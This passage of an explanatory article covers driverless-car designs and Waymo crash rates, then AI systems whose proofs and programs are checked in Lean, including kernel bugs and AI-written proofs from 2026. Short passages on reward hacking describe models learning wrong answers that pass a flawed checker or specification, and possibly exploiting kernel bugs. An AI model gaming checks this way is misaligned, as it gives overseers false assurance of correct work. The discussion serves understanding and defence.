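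Judging by the companies' own accounts, few systems fit either description completely. Waymo, which runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, started with separate modules. In December 2025 it described a large model whose parts train together and pass learned information to each other, but which also outputs recognisable objects and road features. A separate layer checks the model's proposed path. The system therefore combines much of the flexibility of end-to-end training with designed structure.

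Tesla is closer to the end-to-end type. In 2024 it said that a network trained on video had replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city driving. Its engineers have since described extra outputs that people can interpret, however, such as the three-dimensional layout of the scene. The British company Wayve has pursued end-to-end driving since its founding in 2017, but its cars still follow a route from ordinary navigation software. None of these companies has published its complete system, so outsiders can't measure how much of the driving each part does.

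### Crash rates per mile

The most detailed public figures come from Waymo itself. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with those of everyone driving ordinary passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding motorways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. The figures include crashes regardless of fault.

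| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag inflated in the car itself | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

The first row means that Waymo had about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo's advantage is largest at junctions, where it had 15 injury crashes instead of an expected 404. The advantage is much smaller for rear-end collisions, with 88 instead of an expected 169, and these make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

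Waymo raised the human figure for injury crashes because an estimated 32% of them are not reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%, rather than 82%. The human group also includes drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars. The figures therefore show that Waymo's cars crash less than the average driver, but not how much less they crash than a sober, attentive driver in a new car. Deaths are too rare for a precise comparison at this mileage, since American drivers average a little over one death per 100 million miles.

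An outside study found a similar reduction in injuries. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American insurers, compared about 50 million driverless miles with human driving in the same places. Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile. They had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police, but that reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the rate was 4% higher, on a small sample. Waymo reports its largest reduction in injury crashes, 90%, in San Francisco. The two San Francisco results can both be right, since they count different crashes and Waymo adjusts for which streets its cars use.

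### Why crash rates can't decide between designs

Comparing Waymo's rate with Tesla's can't show whether modules or end-to-end training made the difference, because the two companies' cars differ in too many other ways. Waymo uses laser scanners, radar, cameras and detailed maps made in advance, while Tesla relies mainly on cameras. A laser scanner measures distance directly, so it could prevent a crash whichever software the car has.

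Waymo's and Tesla's systems also drive in different places. Waymo chooses its service areas and notes that its cities get no appreciable snow. Most miles on Tesla's system come from customers, who drive in all kinds of places, including motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile. A system's crash rate can therefore reflect how easy or difficult its roads are.

Tesla and Waymo also differ in how people help the car. Most Tesla customers must watch the road and take over when necessary, so the crash rate reflects both the software and the driver. An attentive driver can prevent a crash that the software would have caused, but one who trusts the software too much may fail to. Waymo's cars have nobody at the wheel, but remote staff can give guidance when the software requests help with an uncertain situation, so Waymo's crash rate doesn't measure the software alone either.

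Reporting rules make the gap harder to interpret. American regulators require companies to report many minor driverless-car crashes that ordinary drivers would never report, and they require less reporting for cars that a person supervises. A count of all reported collisions would make the company with the strictest reporting look the most dangerous, so Waymo's comparison concentrates on crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags, which are harder to overlook.

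Isolating the effect of the design would require running both kinds of software in the same cars, with the same sensors and on the same streets. ECMWF can nearly do this for forecasting, because two models can forecast the same day from the same starting data without affecting the weather. Two cars can't drive through the same traffic, because each car's actions change how everyone else behaves. A simulator can repeat a scene for both, but the result also depends on how realistically the simulated drivers and pedestrians react.

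## Trained systems whose output is checked against a specification

In Waymo's cars, a trained model proposes a path and a separate layer checks it. Designers can divide the work this way whenever an answer is easier to check than to find. The model can attempt a wide range of problems, and a small specified program rejects answers that don't meet the specification. This has worked best in mathematics, where AI systems proved several famous conjectures in 2026 and a proof checker confirmed every step.

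### The arithmetic of proposing and checking

Suppose that each attempt a model makes at a problem has a probability p of being right, independently of the others. The chance that n attempts include at least one right answer is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If each attempt has a 5% chance of being right, then 100 attempts include at least one right answer 99.4% of the time. But 95% of the attempts are wrong, so this is of little use to someone who can't tell which ones are right.

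Now add a checker that passes every right attempt and also passes a share f of the wrong ones by mistake. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is

$$\frac{(1-p)f}{p + (1-p)f}$$

Suppose 5% of a system's answers are right, and the check passes all of those and a fraction f = 0.1% of the wrong ones. Out of 100,000 answers, 5,000 right ones and 95 wrong ones pass, so about 2% of the accepted answers are wrong, compared with 95% of the unchecked ones.

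The same checker does much worse on harder problems:

| Attempts that are right | Attempts needed for a 99% chance of a right one | Accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 459 | 9% |
| 0.1% | about 4,600 | 50% |
| 0.01% | about 46,000 | 91% |

Right answers become rarer down the table, but the checker passes wrong ones at the same rate, so a larger share of the answers it passes are wrong. A famous open problem therefore needs a checker that almost never passes a wrong answer.

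Real attempts are not independent either. If a model misinterprets a problem, it may fail every time, and more attempts only create more chances for a wrong answer to pass the checker.

A wrong specification removes the benefit. For example, a program that always returns an empty list can pass an incomplete specification of sorting. That program is easier to write than one that sorts, so a model that keeps trying until something passes may well stop there.

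### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, calls it the most popular such language among mathematicians and uses it mainly because of Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that Lean has checked. Taylor adds that mathematicians can now use recent AI models to verify their own papers in Lean.

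Ordinary programming languages have types, such as "whole number" or "piece of text", and reject a program that multiplies two pieces of text. In Lean, a mathematical statement is also a type, and a proof is an object of that type. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. To check a long proof, Lean only has to confirm that every function in it receives the type of object it requires, which needs no mathematical insight.

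People and AI models rarely write out these objects themselves. They write short instructions, such as "split this into two cases", and a large part of Lean called the elaborator works out the details. A much smaller program, the kernel, then checks the finished object and should reject it if the elaborator or the AI model has made a mistake. Readers therefore don't have to trust whoever wrote the proof and can focus on the kernel and the statement.

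### Bugs in the kernel

Even a small kernel can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Nobody, including Kumar, had found a counterexample. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel skipped a check on one part of certain definitions. An invalid expression there could make it accept a proof of a false statement, from which anything follows, including the negation of the conjecture.

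De Moura, who created Lean, reports that the developers had a fix ready an hour after someone identified the bug. The elaborator would have caught the invalid expression, but programmers can bypass the elaborator and send a definition straight to the kernel. Some people suggested closing this route, but De Moura rejected the idea because an attacker could get around any such barrier, so the kernel has to reject bad definitions on its own.

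Careful users also run other checkers, written separately by different people, in the hope that no two share a bug. But the main one, nanoda, also accepted the false disproof, in a version that was a week out of date and had a bug unrelated to the first checker's. Knight and Leveson had already found that separately written programs often fail on the same inputs.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) criticised Lean's design and wrote that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that a search with an OpenAI security model had found several more mistakes in the kernel, and that nanoda, an independent checker, caught all of them. Independent checkers therefore help, though these bugs came from a deliberate search, not from false proofs that someone had believed.

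The next step was to verify the checker itself. The main example in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) is con-leche, a checker that Claude wrote under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. Claude also wrote a proof that whatever con-leche accepts holds in ordinary set theory, provided set theory is consistent. The proof rules out programming mistakes in the checking method, but it doesn't cover the compiler that turns con-leche into machine instructions, or the runtime, the basic code con-leche needs while running. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into another language, Rust, and proved that the translation follows the same method. For compiler bugs to let a false proof past both versions, both languages' compilers would need bugs that let through the same false proof.

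The concern about the runtime is reasonable. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes a bug in the function that Lean uses to cut up text. The bug made a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem appear on the screen marked as checked, although the kernel had no such bug.

### Proofs by AI in 2026

In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. Roughly, the conjecture is that waves can focus extremely sharply only for a short time. According to InternetUA's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026), the models produced the proof on 18 October and a Lean version the next day. The result covers every dimension and also settles the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture. Mathematicians had previously proved local smoothing in two dimensions and Kakeya in three.

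On 23 November, first Anthropic and then OpenAI published proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the most famous open problem in computer science, P versus NP. VP ≠ VNP concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger grids have more products, and the permanent adds them all, while the determinant subtracts half of them. Computers can calculate a determinant quickly. In the late 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that nobody can calculate the permanent quickly, because the number of additions and multiplications required grows faster than any polynomial in n, the number of rows.

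As Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, summarises the results, Anthropic's proof gives a minimum number of operations of about

$$e^{c(\log n)^{4/3}}$$

for some positive constant c, and OpenAI's has 5/4 in place of 4/3. A polynomial such as n^k equals e^(k log n). For large enough n, (log n)^(4/3) exceeds any fixed multiple of log n, so no polynomial number of operations is enough.

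Both proofs came with Lean versions, which Aaronson says certify them considerably beyond what journals normally require. 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) puts Anthropic's Lean version at 73,000 lines and OpenAI's at 440,000.

Producing such proofs has become cheap. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of finding solutions to ten open problems at roughly $2,000. On 6 October, OpenAI released results on 372 of about 4,000 major problems it had given a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 were full solutions, so the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it attempted. With a success rate that low, the results would be nearly useless without a way to tell which problems the model had solved.

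Not all of the papers had a complete Lean proof, and OpenAI later withdrew three because of a sign error. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, none of the three had a Lean version, while about 45% of all the papers had some Lean code. This is only weak evidence that checking works, because if withdrawals had nothing to do with Lean, all three would still have come from papers without Lean code about one time in six.

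### Whether the statement means what people intended

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but not that this statement is the one people care about. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

*For all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.*

In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This mistake would do little harm, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone added the condition that a is both larger and smaller than b, no numbers would satisfy it, and the theorem would be trivially true.

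The checking of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 shows how people can deal with this. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about the zeta function, which is closely connected to how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge released an AI-written Lean proof of 17 million lines. The statement takes up one line:

*If zeta is 0 at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2.*

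This line was already in Mathlib, where experts in number theory had examined it and the definitions it uses. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers then confirmed the proof within a day:

1. They put Mathlib's statement in a separate file that contained nothing by Alpöge.
2. Dozens of people compiled the proof and got identical files.
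3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in the proof was exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several checkers, by different programmers and in different languages, accepted the proof.

Nobody had to read the 17 million lines to know that the theorem is true. In the log published with *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), nanoda took 28 minutes to check the proof and con-leche took just over three. An older version of con-leche would not process the proof because it didn't support one of the definitions. This is consistent with con-leche's guarantee, which is only that it never accepts a false proof, not that it accepts every true one.

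Other statements are much harder to read. Xena points out that the Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that are not in Mathlib. The classification of finite simple groups, which an AI system from the company Axiom has proved in Lean, needs about 5,600 lines of definitions. An error in any of these definitions could change what the theorem means.

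People also have to check whether a Lean file contains the paper's main theorem. In about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code did not state that theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not said otherwise, but someone who sees a paper next to a Lean file could easily assume that they match.

There is a similar dispute about the exponential time hypothesis, a long-held assumption about the minimum time needed to solve certain logic puzzles. Models from both companies refuted it in October. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Lean proof covers a weaker theorem than the one the company announced. Anthropic used AI models to compare its Lean proof with the printed one, so a reader who relies on that comparison has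 to trust those models, even though the Lean proof itself doesn't require trusting a model.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, does not correspond to its written proof. They also prove that translating mathematical prose faithfully into Lean is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result covers every possible ambiguity in every possible text, so it is little evidence about whether an expert can read one short statement correctly. If the Lean statement expresses the theorem correctly, the theorem is true even if the written proof is wrong. But a mathematician who wants to learn why the theorem is true needs the written proof, and checking a different proof in Lean doesn't show that the written one is correct.

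### Programs that come with proofs

The same method works for software. A person writes a specification in a formal language, a model writes a program and a proof that the program meets it, and a checker accepts or rejects the proof. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) measured how often models succeeded at this in Lean, Verus and Dafny. Dafny has a built-in prover that finds many steps of a proof by itself.

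| Task | Best single model | At least one model |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the proofs of 782 existing Dafny programs | 89.2% | 96.8% |
| 157 tasks in Dafny | 76.4% | 87.3% |
| The same kind of tasks in Verus | 30.7% | 46.8% |
| 4,006 tasks in Lean | 38.0% | 41.8% |

A user can try every model and keep any program that passes the checker, so the last column is a realistic measure of what users could get. The nine models mostly failed on the same Verus tasks, so at least one model succeeded on only 46.8% of them. If their failures had been independent, that figure would have been about 89%.

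Adding an informal description to the formal specification did not help overall. GPT-5's success rate fell from 76.4% to 68.8% in Dafny and from 30.7% to 22.4% in Verus.

These figures are an outdated measure of ability, because models have since written proofs of millions of lines. Short, self-contained tasks are also easier than maintaining a real program, so *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) also tests models on Dalek Bench, where they must complete and repair proofs inside an existing code repository.

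The effort of writing proofs by hand kept most programmers from using formal verification, as seL4's history shows. In *We have proof automation now*, the programmer Langley (2026) thinks language models could change this, because once a statement is right, almost any proof of it will do. To test this, Langley built a Lean program that decompresses files in the Zstandard format. Much of the work was understanding the format, and Langley had to read one part of the official description half a dozen times. A formal specification is only as good as its writer's understanding. In Luu's trial with the same format, agents working without a human-written specification proved statements unrelated to their code.

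Con-leche is one of the most useful verified programs that AI has written so far, and its specification was unusually clear, since it only had to never accept a false proof. Most software has no specification that clear. *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (Leangineering, 2026) describes a complete blogging website, including the server and the pages, that its developer wrote in Lean. The developer proved only a few of the website's properties and used a set of tests as the specification for the rest. The developer thinks the result is more robust than an average web app but only "somewhat" ready for production.

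Bugs can therefore remain in anything the proof doesn't cover, as they do in software that people verified by hand. If proofs become easier to produce, developers may be able to verify more of a program, but it still has to run on a compiler and an operating system and exchange data with unverified programs. A website could have a correct proof that it never shows one customer's orders to another, and still reveal them through a bug in the database it uses.

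### Training on a checker's verdicts

Developers can also use a checker to train the model. The model attempts a problem several times, and each attempt scores 1 if the checker accepts it and 0 if not. Training then makes the accepted attempts more likely. The objective is as simple as winning at Go, but it comes from a specification. It needs neither human examples nor a grader model that interprets written rules.

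Training on checked attempts only works on problems that the model can sometimes solve. Each attempt is scored relative to its group's average, so the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. If 5% of attempts at a problem are right, 66% of groups of eight contain no success. Groups of 64 reduce this to about 4% but require eight times as many attempts. Developers can instead start with easier problems and move to harder ones as the model improves.

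Training also makes a checker's mistakes more harmful. Suppose that only 0.01% of attempts are right and the checker passes 0.1% of wrong ones. Then about ten out of every eleven rewards go to wrong answers. Training on those rewards teaches the model to produce the kind of wrong answer that passes, so the checker's error rate rises above 0.1%. A gap in the specification has the same effect as a bug in the checker, and can be harder to notice.

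Some people worried that models would exploit kernel bugs instead of writing real proofs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that the developer has not seen an AI agent try this in Lean without an explicit request. This is reassuring about current models, but verified checkers are a better safeguard because they don't depend on what a model tends to do. It also makes sense to keep using the checker after training, since learning from its results makes a model more likely to be right, but only checking each answer gives a guarantee.

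### Tasks without a checker

For most uses of language models, nobody can write a complete checker, and a partial one helps only with the errors it can detect. Suppose that 10% of a model's translations are wrong, and that 40% of the wrong ones contain an incorrect number or date. A program that catches all of these reduces the share of wrong translations from 10% to about 6%. Producing more candidates doesn't reduce it further, because the program can't detect any of the remaining errors.

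*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, proposes extending checking from mathematics and code to actions in the physical world. In their framework, a verifier uses a world model, which describes the effects of a system's actions, to prove that the system meets a safety specification or to bound the probability that it doesn't.

Managing an electricity grid is a plausible use. A trained model could propose how much each power station should produce, and the verifier could reject any plan that would overload a line. Engineers know the limits of each line and the equations for how current flows, so the specification and the world model already largely exist.

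Critics see the main weakness in the world model, which a mathematical theorem does not need. Andrew Dickson objected in 2024 that proofs are about models, and that nobody can model or measure the physical world precisely enough to get strong guarantees against the threats people worry about most. For example, no one can calculate what every new molecule would do in a human body. Byrnes argues that nobody can specify in advance what an AI system running a company should do, a difficulty that would remain even with a perfect world model.

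The strength of a safety proof depends heavily on its world model. Suppose a proof shows that the chance of a disaster is below one in a million if the world model is right, but there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important. Then the proof guarantees only that the overall risk is below about 1%, and reducing the one in a million to one in a billion would make almost no difference. Likewise, a proof about the Ariane 4's guidance software could have been correct and still not have saved the Ariane 5, because it would have been based on a different rocket.

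The proposal allows for some of this. A world model can include several theories, with the uncertainty of each, and a system can be limited to plans that are safe under all of them. But the more theories the model includes, the fewer plans pass. For a power grid, enough plans would probably remain to keep supplying electricity. For an AI system that gives medical advice or negotiates contracts, a verifier strict enough to rule out every harmful effect might reject nearly everything useful.
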